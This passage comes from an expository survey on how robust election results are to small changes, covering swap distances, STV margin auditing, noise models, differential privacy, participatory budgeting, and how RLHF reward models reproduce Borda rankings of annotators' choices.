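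Shiryaev and colleagues also worked out how large the radius can get when there is only one winner. Their limit applies to any rule that elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first. Lifting each of the m − 1 losers separately to the top of every ballot would take at most n·m(m − 1)/2 swaps in total, so at least one loser can be lifted in nm/2 swaps or fewer. With 100 voters and ten candidates, the radius is therefore at most 500. Borda comes close to this limit if everyone ranks the same candidate first, half the voters rank the others in one order, and the other half rank them in reverse. The greedy search gives a radius of 410 for that election. Under plurality voting, no election of this size has a radius above 88.

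### Other rules with a fast method

The greedy search doesn't work for every rule that adds up points. Under Bloc, a swap matters only if it carries a candidate across the line between places k and k + 1, so several swaps may achieve nothing until one more closes a point. Shiryaev and colleagues have a method that covers all rules with fixed points per position. For each vote i, it first finds z(i, d), the most that d swaps in that vote can take off the gap. It then goes through the votes in order and computes N(i, d), the smallest gap that d swaps in the first i votes can leave:

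$$N(i,d) = \max\Big\{0,\; \min_{0 \le d' \le d}\big(N(i-1,\,d-d') - z(i,d')\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner minimum is taken over every way of dividing the swaps between vote i and the earlier votes. The candidate catches up at the smallest d for which N(n, d) is zero. Running this for every pair gives the radius for SNTV and Bloc as well. Approval voting is simpler still, because each approval added for *p* narrows the gap by one point. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore find that the number of approvals to add equals the gap at the boundary.

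These problems are easy partly because one candidate only has to catch up with one other, and every swap counts equally. In swap bribery, each swap has its own price, and a particular candidate has to beat all the rest. Elkind and colleagues found this problem NP-hard for many of the usual voting rules. According to *Multivariate Analysis of Swap Bribery* (2010), the problem is NP-complete under k-approval, the single-winner counterpart of Bloc, even with a single voter.

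### When even one swap is hard to judge

k-Copeland also gives candidates separate scores, and a swap never costs it more than one member, yet Bredereck and colleagues show that its radius is NP-hard to compute. A swap changes a Copeland score only if it tips a whole head-to-head contest, and moving a candidate several places up one ballot helps in several contests at once. It is then hard to say which ballots to change. Their proof for weakly stable rules uses a similar difficulty. One candidate has to win back lost contests against a list of rivals, and each of the relevant voters ranks three of these rivals at the top. Lifting the candidate to first place on such a ballot helps against those three, so the cheapest plan is the smallest set of ballots that covers the whole list. This is the set cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

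| Rule | Does one swap change the result? | What is the radius? |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV, Bloc, k-Borda | Easy | Easy |
| k-Copeland | Easy | NP-hard |
| Chamberlin–Courant | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| STV, if every way of breaking ties counts | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For k-Copeland, it is easy to find out whether one swap can change the result by trying every possible swap. With 100 voters and ten candidates there are 900, and recomputing the winners after each is quick. Trying every sequence of five swaps is impractical, because there are about 590 trillion. For Chamberlin–Courant, even trying all 900 single swaps doesn't help, because it is hard to check whether the result has changed.

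The easiest of these proofs to follow is for approval ballots, in *Robustness Radius for Chamberlin-Courant on Restricted Domains* (Misra and Sonar, 2019). It starts from another NP-hard problem, which is to decide, given a list of clubs and their members, whether there are k people who between them belong to every club. The corresponding election has k seats, and its candidates are the people plus k outsiders. For each club and each outsider there is one voter, who approves the club's members and that outsider. Under the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant, a voter is satisfied if the committee includes at least one candidate they approve, so a committee of the k outsiders satisfies everybody. That committee therefore always wins, but another may tie with it.

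With two seats and three clubs, {Ann, Bob}, {Bob, Cy} and {Cy, Dee}, Bob and Cy satisfy all six voters, as the two outsiders do, so the two committees tie. If one voter withdraws their approval of an outsider, the outsiders lose that voter and the tie is broken. If the three clubs instead have no members in common, no two people cover all three, and every committee except the two outsiders leaves at least two voters without an approved candidate. Adding or removing one approval affects only one voter, so the outsiders still win alone. Misra and Sonar prove that one change is enough whenever k people can cover all the clubs, and that otherwise the outsiders lead by at least two voters, so one change is not enough. A fast test for whether one change is enough would therefore also solve the club problem.

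For rankings, Bredereck and colleagues build an election in which a certain committee either ties with another or leads by at least four points. One swap can narrow a lead by at most two points, so whether one swap can change the result again depends on whether there is a tie. The problem stays NP-hard even for someone who already knows a winning committee.

The result for STV holds even with one seat, but it depends on how ties are treated. Bredereck and colleagues count a committee as winning if some way of breaking ties would elect it, and deciding whether such a way exists is NP-hard. Real elections usually settle ties by a fixed procedure. If that procedure is a known order of the candidates, the question about a single swap is easy to answer by rerunning the count after each of the n(m − 1) possible swaps.

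### Few candidates, few voters or few seats

NP-hardness applies to the problem for elections of any size, but a funding agency may have only a handful of experts. Bredereck and colleagues give algorithms whose running time grows very quickly only with the number of candidates, or only with the number of voters, so they can handle a large election if that number is small.

An election with few candidates can be described by the number of voters who hold each ranking. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, so 120 numbers are enough however many people vote. An integer program (an optimisation problem in whole numbers) can then find how many voters should move from each ranking to each other one, with each move weighted by its swap distance. This method works for k-Copeland, Chamberlin–Courant and STV. But ten candidates can be ranked in 3.6 million ways. For swap bribery, *A Unifying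 Framework for Manipulation Problems* (2018) gives a formulation that cuts the running time from double to single exponential in the number of candidates.

With few voters, the algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant tries every way of dividing them into k groups that would each share a representative. The best representative for a group is its Borda winner, so this finds the winning committee. To find the smallest number of swaps, the algorithm computes, for each group and candidate, how many more points the group would get from that candidate than from the current committee if the candidate moved up a given number of places. It then looks for the combination of candidates that ties with the current committee after the fewest swaps, leaving out one current member at a time so that the new committee is different. With three seats, ten voters give at most 59,049 divisions, which a computer can check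 quickly, but a hundred voters give up to about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to check.

The corresponding result for STV is only of theoretical interest. With n voters, n² swaps are always enough to push a winner so far down every ballot that they lose, and candidates who start far enough down can't affect the outcome. This limits the number of swap sequences to try, but the bound is about 10⁶² for five voters.

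Misra and Sonar's algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant is fast when there are few seats. It compares the winning committee with each rival committee, and the k-Borda argument carries over almost unchanged. Moving a voter's representative on the rival committee up one place closes the gap by one point, or by two if it passes the voter's representative on the winning committee. If the gap is at most r, r swaps are enough, and if it is more than 2r, they are not. If the gap is r + s, with s between 1 and r, the rival needs s of these passings, so the algorithm checks whether the s that take the fewest swaps take at most r in total. The number of committees grows roughly like mᵏ. There are 120 possible committees with three seats and ten candidates, but about 17 trillion in the earlier example with ten seats and 100 candidates. Bredereck and colleagues' hardness proof makes it unlikely that any algorithm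 can keep k out of the exponent of m.

Real preferences may be more orderly than the ones in these proofs, which could make the problem easier. Voters are single-crossing if they can be lined up so that, for every pair of candidates, the preference changes at most once along the line. They are single-peaked if the candidates can be lined up so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. In both cases, fast algorithms can find a Chamberlin–Courant winner. But Misra and Sonar show that if the preference for each pair may change up to six times along the line of voters, it is still NP-hard to tell whether one swap can change the result. They leave the single-crossing and single-peaked cases open. If the voters must stay single-peaked or single-crossing after the swaps, even ties are no longer easy to handle, because the swap that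 would break a tie may not be allowed.

### Margins in real STV elections

Ireland, Malta, Scotland and Australia, among other places, use STV for public elections, and auditors there need to know margins despite the hardness results. In *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins*, Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025) compute a range for the margin rather than an exact value. Any set of altered ballots that elects somebody else gives an upper bound. To establish a lower bound, they have to show that no set smaller than that bound would change who is elected.

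Their running example has 1,230 ballots, three seats and a quota of 308.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 400 | C > D |
| 350 | E |
| 250 | A |
| 120 | B > A > C |
| 110 | C > E > D |

In this version of STV, an elected candidate's ballots pass to the next choice at a reduced value. C has 510 first-place votes, 202 more than the quota, so each of C's ballots transfers at a value of 202/510, or about 0.4. They all go to D, because E already has a quota, which gives D 202 votes. E takes the second seat, and none of E's ballots names another candidate. B, who has 120 votes, is then eliminated, and B's ballots raise A from 250 votes to 370, so A wins the last seat.

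If 65 of A's ballots went to B instead, the two would tie for last place with 185 each, and the count could eliminate A. The margin is therefore at most 65. To check whether fewer would be enough, the algorithm builds a tree of all the ways the count could go. The first round could elect or eliminate any of the five candidates, which makes ten branches. To be elected first, E would have to overtake C, which takes 80 altered ballots, and the other three would need even more. The count can't eliminate anyone first unless C falls below the quota, which takes 203 altered ballots. All these numbers are above 65, so the algorithm drops nine of the ten branches and follows only the one where C wins the first seat. It continues round by round, always extending the branch with the lowest bound. No branch that changes the winners needs fewer than 65 altered ballots, so the margin is exactly 65.

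An important improvement in the 2025 version is that its bound includes changes that will be needed later in the count. When C and E have won their seats, no ballots have been changed yet, so the older method gave this branch a bound of zero. But another candidate still has to beat A to the last seat. D is the closest, about 48 votes behind A, so at least 24 ballots must change. The higher bound lets the algorithm discard hopeless branches sooner.

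Blom and colleagues tested the method on 230 real contests: 200 from Scotland's 2022 council elections, 24 from an earlier study and six for the Australian Senate. In 11 of the 24 older contests, the best lower bound equals the upper bound, so the margin is known exactly. In another ten, the bounds are at most five ballots apart. Of the 24, the Irish constituency of Meath has the widest gap, with a margin between 854 and 1,113. The bounds for the Senate contests are much further apart. For the Australian Capital Territory in 2022, which had 23 candidates, they were 57 and 11,078.

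The same team has since improved the method further. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2026) reports exact margins for 19 of 37 contests, and in all 21 contests from Glasgow's 2007 council election the upper and lower bounds are within 12 ballots of each other. For the Capital Territory in 2022, the lower bound rose only to 319, so an auditor has to assume that the contest was close, although it may not have been.

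An audit has to check more ballots when the lower bound is loose. For the Northern Territory's 2022 Senate contest, the new method raised the bound from 474 ballots to 5,092. Blom and colleagues estimate that if one ballot in a thousand doesn't match its paper record, an audit would have to check about 55 ballots on average with the new bound and more than 1,000 with the old one. If one in a hundred doesn't match, the average would be 106 with the new bound and almost 100,000 with the old one.

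All these STV figures are numbers of ballots, not swaps. In Glasgow's Pollokshields ward in 2007, altering three of 9,567 ballots would have changed who won. Even if every voter had ranked all nine candidates, the general inequality between the two measures would only show that the radius is between 3 and 108. But many STV voters list only a few candidates, so counting swaps first requires a definition of what it means to swap a listed candidate with one the voter left out.

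## How often do random ranking errors change the result?

In one of the k-Borda elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, 20 well-chosen swaps closed the gap between the last elected candidate, *a*, and the first one left out, *p*. Twenty random swaps would almost certainly not change the result. The chance of picking exactly those 20 from the 900 possible swaps is less than one in 10⁴⁰. Most random swaps involve neither candidate, and the others largely cancel out. If *a* and *p* are never at the top or bottom of a ballot, a random swap is as likely to move either of them up as down, so on average the gap stays the same. After 20 random swaps, it has typically changed by about three points in either direction.

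### The same margin, different odds

Random swaps can still change the result when the lead is small, but a small lead alone doesn't determine how likely that is. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) compares two plurality elections that candidate *a* wins by 50 votes to 49.

| | First election | Second election |
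|---|---|---|
| 50 voters | a > b > … | a > … > b |
| 49 voters | b > … > a | b > a > … |

In both elections, a single swap on one ballot can change the result. Each election has ten candidates and 891 possible swaps. In the first, any one of 50 swaps puts *b* above *a* at the top of a ballot, so that *b* wins by 50 to 49. Another 49 swaps each take a vote from *b* and give it to a candidate with no chance of winning. In the second election, 50 swaps each take a vote from *a* without giving it to *b*, which produces a tie, and 49 each move a vote from *b* to *a*. Random ranking errors therefore tend to reduce *a*'s lead in the first election and increase it in the second.

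To measure this, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Winners*, define the probability that candidate c wins after r random swaps as

$$P_c(r) = \frac{\text{number of elections at swap distance } r \text{ in which } c \text{ wins}}{\text{number of elections at swap distance } r}.$$

This measure is more forgiving than the radius because a candidate who ties for first place still counts as winning. In the first election, $P_a(1)$ is 841/891, or about 94%, and in the second it is 100%. Calculating the overall probability that the result is wrong also requires knowing how many errors to expect, which depends on the voters or annotators, not on the voting rule.

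### The Mallows model

The usual way to describe random errors in a ranking is the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It starts from a central ranking v* and makes other rankings less likely the more swaps they are away from it. The probability of a ranking v is

$$\Pr(v) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(v,v^*)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1\cdot(1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)\cdots(1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{m-1}),$$

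where d is the swap distance, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each further swap multiplies the probability by φ. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, Z is 2.625. The central ranking has a probability of 38%, each of the two rankings one swap away has 19%, each of the two at distance two has 9.5%, and the complete reversal has just under 5%. At φ = 0 only the central ranking can occur, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

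Researchers use the model to generate artificial elections by drawing every vote around one central ranking. They also use it to add noise to an existing election by replacing each ballot with one drawn around it. With this added noise, the original winner's chance of still winning is an average of the probabilities P(r), weighted by how likely the noise is to produce r swaps in total.

The same φ produces more swaps on a longer ballot, so the 2022 study rescales it to a noise level, x. The expected number of swaps per ballot is then x · m(m − 1)/4, where m is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, a level of 0.1 gives an average of 2.25 swaps per ballot, and a level of 1 gives 22.5, which makes the ballots unrelated to the original votes.

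The model simplifies by treating errors as equally likely in every part of the ballot. A voter probably knows their favourite better than the order of their eighth and ninth choices, so the model may overstate how often errors change the result under plurality voting, where only first places count.

### Committees under random swaps

Bredereck and colleagues ran the main experiment on committees chosen from rankings. Each election had 50 voters, ten candidates and three seats, and the votes came from four sources:

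- impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely;
- a Mallows model with φ drawn at random between 0 and 1;
- a mixture of two such Mallows models;
- real rankings of types of sushi, from which the simulation drew votes at random.

For each source and each rule, 200 simulations swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the rankings. Each simulation stopped when the result changed or after 1,000 swaps.

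On average, k-Borda needed the most swaps and k-Copeland the second most. Chamberlin–Courant, STV and, to some extent, SNTV changed after fewer swaps. The pattern was much the same with five seats. It also matches the robustness levels, except for SNTV, which has level 1 but was fairly easy to change, probably because it has so few points to distribute. When 50 voters choose at random among ten candidates, each candidate gets about five first-place votes, so the third and fourth candidates are often tied or one vote apart.

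The number of swaps needed to change the committee also depended on the source of the votes, and was higher when voters agreed more. The committees in the sushi elections changed after relatively few swaps, so Bredereck and colleagues conclude that people's tastes in sushi don't cluster closely around one ranking.

The experiment's design limits these averages in three ways. Simulations that reached 1,000 swaps, or 20 per ballot, without a change were counted as 1,000, so the averages understate how robust the safest elections were. The experiment used a version of STV with alphabetical tie-breaking because the full version, which considers every way of breaking ties, took too long to compute. The simulations also stopped at the first change of any size, so the averages don't distinguish losing one member from losing all three.

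### How long does a single winner survive?

The most detailed experiments concern elections with one winner. In 2020, Boehmer and colleagues studied 800 artificial elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, drawn from many models of how people vote. They measured noise as a share of the largest possible swap distance, which is 45 swaps per ballot. For each election, they looked for the 50%-winner threshold, the smallest noise level at which the original winner wins less than half the time.

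To estimate how often random ranking errors change the winner, the study drew 500 elections at each of 20 noise levels (0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1) and counted how many the original winner still won. Each election had to be at exactly the chosen distance from the original. Making r random swaps would not guarantee this, because a later swap can undo an earlier one, so the procedure first decides how many swaps each ballot receives and then draws a ranking at that distance from the ballot. With three candidates, for example, 1, 2, 2 and 1 rankings lie at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from a given ballot. Two voters can therefore be a total of two swaps away from their original votes in 1·2 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 8 ways, and the first ballot receives no swaps with probability 2/8, one with 4/8 and two with 2/8.

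Sampling is needed because exact counting is hard. Under plurality, it is easy to find the fewest swaps that make a given candidate win, but Boehmer and colleagues prove that counting the ways to make that candidate win with exactly r swaps is #P-hard. This means the counting problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and no fast algorithm for it is known.

The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to form k pairs that share no member, given a list of which left-hand people could work with which right-hand people. Finding one way is easy, but counting them all is #P-hard. In the corresponding election, the people on the list are candidates, and every candidate has n first places except *b*, who has n + k, and *a*, who has n − k. Candidate *p*, with n, wins only if k first places pass from *b* to *a* without anyone else ending up above n. Passing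 each first place takes three swaps. One voter moves a left-hand person above *b*, a second replaces that person with a right-hand partner, and a third replaces the partner with *a*. The second voter exists only if the two people are listed as a pair, so the ways for *p* to win with 3k swaps correspond exactly to the ways of forming k pairs.

An estimate is good enough for most purposes. With 500 samples, the chance that an estimated probability is off by more than ten percentage points is below 0.1%. But sampling will usually miss a rare combination of harmful swaps, so it can't replace a search for the radius.

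The lead over the runner-up did not reliably predict the threshold unless it was large. One plurality winner led by only three votes but still won more than half the time until the swap distance reached 0.35, or almost 16 swaps per ballot. In four other elections with leads of at most four votes, a rival won a considerable share of the samples at a distance of 0.0125, about half a swap per ballot, and the original winner soon fell below 50%. With a lead of ten votes, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. With a lead above 25 votes, it was always higher than 0.2.

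The strongest challenger wasn't always the runner-up either. In one election, the candidate in seventh place became the most likely winner at a distance of about 0.1. Many voters ranked this candidate near the top but not first, so a few swaps per ballot gave them many first places.

Borda winners usually withstood more random errors than plurality winners, and their lead in points was a better guide to how robust they were. Candidates who won by more than 50 Borda points were very safe, and those who won by about 20 typically remained the most likely winner until there were many errors. When the lead was under ten points, the result was unpredictable. Winners were less robust when there were more candidates, especially under plurality, where most elections with 20 candidates had a threshold of 0.15 or less.

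The 2022 study added three more rules and generated its elections from the Mallows model. Copeland and Borda gave the most robust winners. Bucklin, which counts lower and lower places on each ballot until a candidate has a majority, came next, followed by STV and plurality. When the votes were random, the average threshold was about 0.2 for plurality and STV and about 0.4 for the other three. These thresholds use the rescaled Mallows noise, so 0.4 means the same expected number of swaps as a distance of 0.2 in the earlier study.

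However, a high threshold isn't always desirable. Suppose 52 voters rank ten candidates from c1 down to c10 and the other 48 rank them in the opposite order. Under STV, c10 can overtake c1 only by climbing nine places on several ballots, so random swaps rarely change the winner. Under Copeland, c2 can overtake c1 by moving up one place on just three ballots. But c1 wins by only a slim majority in a deeply divided electorate, and Boehmer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect such a winner to be too robust.

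*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) compares voting rules for systems that predict how people would rank the options in a dilemma and then aggregate the predictions. It proves that Borda is robust to prediction errors, while a wide family of rules based on pairwise majorities, including Copeland, is not. Copeland can still do well on average, as it did in the simulations, and fail badly in particular elections. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka also studied the worst case in *On the robustness of preference aggregation in noisy environments* (2007), and found that some prominent rules are very robust and others very fragile.

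### Races, councils and parliaments

In 2022, Boehmer and colleagues also tested real results, starting with the 38 Formula 1 seasons from 1981 to 2018. They treated the drivers as candidates, each race as a vote ranking them by finishing position, and the points system of the time as the voting rule.

The average threshold was 0.36, which Boehmer and colleagues consider surprisingly low. But in a season the size of 2007, that is roughly 700 swaps, so luck played little part in the typical title. Eight seasons were much closer, with thresholds below 0.1. In 2007 the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. Of the 357 possible single swaps, 20 would have made him lose the title, and with an average of five random swaps across the season, he lost it in 22% of samples.

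| Season | Champion's lead | Effect of random swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 point | Loses in 22% of samples at a noise level of 0.0025 |
| 2008 | 1 point | Remains clearly the most likely winner up to 0.5 |
| 1988 | 3 points | A rival becomes more likely to win by 0.0275 |
| 2010 | 6 points | Falls below 50% at 0.0475 |
| 2014 | 42 points | Loses in 10% of samples at 0.04, falls below 50% at 0.4325 |

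The 1994 season shows how winning many races can leave a champion vulnerable to ranking swaps, because a driver in first place can only move down. The champion won eight of the 16 races, came second in two and scored nothing in the other six, finishing one point ahead. Of the 12 swaps that involved him, eight would have reduced his score by four points and two would have reduced it by two, so any one of these ten would have given the runner-up the title.

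Random errors seemed much less likely to change the result of political elections. In 1,317 Polish towns that elected their councils by district in 2014, each district counted as a voter that ranked the parties by their local results, and the party that came first in the most districts won. Excluding 124 ties, the average threshold was 0.78, and only seven elections were below 0.2. Of the 12 British general elections from 1974 to 2019, only the two in 1974 had thresholds below 0.9. In February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. The threshold was 0.07, or about 89 swaps across 635 constituencies. With an average of 12.67 swaps, Labour lost first place in 11.7% of the samples.

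These political figures need some care because a swap exchanges two parties in a whole constituency's ranking, and the model makes this equally likely whether ten votes or ten thousand separate them. Noise also never adds a party to the ranking of a constituency where it didn't stand. A party that stands everywhere therefore keeps an advantage over one that stands in only a few places, which may explain some of the very high thresholds.

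### Approvals and city budgets

For committees chosen by approval ballots, Faliszewski and colleagues calculate the probability of an unchanged result by dividing the number of ways to add a given number of approvals without changing the winning committees by the total number of ways to add them. Under plain approval voting (AV), a computer can do this quickly because the result depends only on how many new approvals each candidate gets. Suppose ten voters fill one seat, and six of them approve A, five approve B and two approve C. The candidates could gain 4, 5 and 8 more approvals respectively, 17 in total. If one of these is added at random, A remains the only winner unless it goes to B, so the probability of an unchanged result is 12/17, or 71%. With two new approvals, it is 86/136, or 63%.

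Under satisfaction approval voting (SAV), the same count is #P-complete. SAV splits each voter's single point among the candidates they approve, so the effect of a new approval depends on which ballot it is added to. Finding the smallest harmful number of approvals is easy under both rules.

In their 2022 experiments, Faliszewski and colleagues measured how often the committee changed and how many of its ten members lost their seats. Besides the similarity between AV and the proportional rules, they found that more varied votes made committees easier to change, as with rankings. Committees were also easier to change when voters approved about 30% of the 100 candidates than when they approved about 10%. This is partly because the experiment measured noise in percentages, so removing 1% of approvals meant removing about 30 in the first case and ten in the second. That doesn't explain why adding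 approvals had a larger effect in the first case, because adding 1% of the missing approvals meant adding about 70 there and 90 in the second.

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on city projects that each have their own cost, and the result is a set of projects that fits the budget rather than a committee of fixed size. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) randomly added and removed approvals in real votes from the Pabulib collection. The two greedy rules, which go through the projects in order of approvals or of approvals per unit of cost, had the highest average thresholds. Phragmén's rule and a version of the Method of Equal Shares, which both aim for proportionality, were less robust. This difference between simple and proportional rules had nearly vanished in the artificial approval elections.

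Very few errors were enough to change some of these results. In a 2019 vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, a part of Warsaw, randomly flipping 0.24% of the approvals changed the outcome more than half the time. Boehmer and colleagues also tracked how likely individual projects were to be funded as the noise increased. Some winners quickly became unlikely to receive funding and stayed that way, which suggests that they had won by luck. Others settled at a probability of about 50%, as if they were tied with a rival. For a third group, the probability rose and fell. They recommend that cities run this analysis after every vote, and perhaps fund projects that were effectively tied or unlucky.

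Project costs make exact calculation harder than it is for committees. Suppose a city has a budget of 10 and considers three projects in order of approvals, funding each one it can still afford: a park for 8, a playground for 4 and a library for 5. It funds only the park. If the playground overtakes the park, the city funds the playground, skips the park and has enough left for the library. The library wins because a different project gained approvals. Under this greedy rule, deciding whether a given number of flips can get a project funded is NP-complete, and counting the ways is #P-complete, even with only one voter.

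### Noise added on purpose

Vote organisers sometimes add noise deliberately to protect voters' privacy. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) ask how large the margin must be for the announced winner to be correct with high probability. Their results apply to single-winner votes and count whole ballots instead of swaps.

Differential privacy requires that altering one ballot changes the probability of any announcement by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. A trusted organiser who sees all the ballots can achieve this simply by drawing the announcement at random, giving the true winner a weight of 1 and every other candidate a weight of e^(−εM/2), where M is the margin of victory. With ten candidates and ε = 1, a margin of at least 14 ballots keeps the chance of a wrong announcement below 1%, whether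 there are a hundred voters or a million. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The winner needs a much larger margin if voters don't trust the organiser and randomise their own answers. Suppose there are two candidates, and each voter reports their true choice with probability 3/4 and the other candidate with probability 1/4. To keep the chance of error to 1%, the winner needs a margin of about 200 ballots among 10,000 voters and about 2,000 among a million. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that the margin must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of voters under all the rules they study.

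STV is the most difficult case. If all voters must send their randomised answers at once, the organiser must be able to estimate first-place counts for every set of candidates that might remain, and the margin the known method requires grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Asking the voters again after each elimination avoids this. With a trusted organiser, a small margin would be enough in principle, but the method requires the margin of victory, which is NP-hard to compute for STV. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that no fast private method can match this method's accuracy unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

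## Which voting rule does a reward model apply to its annotators' choices?

If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score, it ranks the answers exactly as Borda does. Much of what holds for k-Borda then also holds for label flips. In practice, a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. This restricts the scores it can give, so its ranking can differ from Borda's.

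### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual way to train a language model on people's judgements. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it, annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Some developers ask for a ranking of several answers instead and convert it into pairs. The developer then fits a reward model r, on the Bradley–Terry assumption that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b with probability

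$$\sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, a 73% chance if its score is one point higher, and a 95% chance if it is three points higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, it multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r_a}$, where $r_a$ is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the scores count.

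| In an election | When selecting the k best answers |
|---|---|
| Voter | An annotator |
| Candidate | One of m answers to the same prompt |
| Ballot | The annotator's choice in each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs |
| Rule | Fit Bradley–Terry scores and sort the answers by score |
| Committee | The k answers with the highest scores |

The voters can be principles instead of people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle in a constitution as a voter, so comparing a pair for helpfulness and for harmlessness gives two votes on that pair.

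### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Suppose n annotators each compare every pair of answers once. Let $w_{ab}$ be the number who prefer a to b, so that $w_{ab} + w_{ba} = n$. The logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{a \ne b} w_{ab} \log \sigma(r_a - r_b),$$

where the sum includes each pair in both orders. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_a} = \sum_{b \ne a} \big( w_{ab} - n\,\sigma(r_a - r_b) \big) = 0.$$

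The first term adds up to the number of comparisons that a won, $W_a$, and the second to the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for a. The best scores therefore predict every answer's total number of wins correctly. If we also count a comparison of a with itself, which contributes n/2 to both sides, this becomes

$$W_a + \frac{n}{2} = n \sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b),$$

with b now running over all the answers, including a. The right-hand side is the same function of the score for every answer, and it increases with the score. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

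An answer's number of wins is also its Borda score. An annotator who ranks an answer in position pos prefers it to m − pos others, which is the number of Borda points the answer receives. So the k answers with the highest Bradley–Terry scores are the k-Borda committee.

An answer that wins all its comparisons has no best finite score, because a higher score always fits better. Developers can avoid this by adding a small penalty for large scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to the right-hand side, so the order stays the same. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

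*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red > green > blue, and three rank blue > red > green. Red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2, so Borda puts red first although a majority put blue first. Solving the equations above gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Comparison | Share of the five people | Prediction of the fitted model |
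|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The predictions for individual pairs are far off, and one gets the majority wrong, but each option's total is right. Blue's two percentages, for example, add up to 120 in both columns. The last step of training can magnify the small difference between red and blue. With β = 1 the odds of red against blue rise by about 36%, and with β = 10 they rise 21-fold.

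A routine choice in preparing the data can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they fit the scores. Each answer then gets one win for every head-to-head contest it won, so the result is the Copeland order, which puts blue first.

### Differences that the data don't record

The derivation does not rely on annotators sharing the same tastes and differing only by chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model fitted to human feedback with "hidden context" ranks the options by Borda count, which they define as the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions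 they followed. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a finite set of options with unrestricted scores, and a small penalty for large scores.

Borda doesn't account for how much a choice matters to each person. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favor the answer that leaves the grant out, so the reward model scores that answer higher. Better fitting can't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the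 order of average benefits from comparisons alone.

In one experiment, the hidden context was the labelling criterion. Some annotators of a public dataset had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The combined model's rate fell between the other two rates, as one would expect from a compromise. This isn't a direct test of the Borda result, because the theorem's conditions don't hold for a language model trained on limited data.

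### When scores depend on features

A reward model has to score new answers from their features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice. A list of numbers $x_a$ describes each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, $r_a = \theta \cdot x_a$. For instance, a developer can use a language model's internal representation of the answer as the features and fit only the weights θ.

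The condition on the wins now becomes much weaker:

$$\sum_a x_a \big( W_a - \widehat{W}_a \big) = 0,$$

where $\widehat{W}_a$ is the number of wins that the model predicts for a. There is one equation for each feature instead of one for each answer. The prediction for an individual answer can be wrong, as long as the errors cancel out across the answers.

A linear reward also rules out many rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. The reward either rises or falls with the feature, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and the middle answer can never come first.

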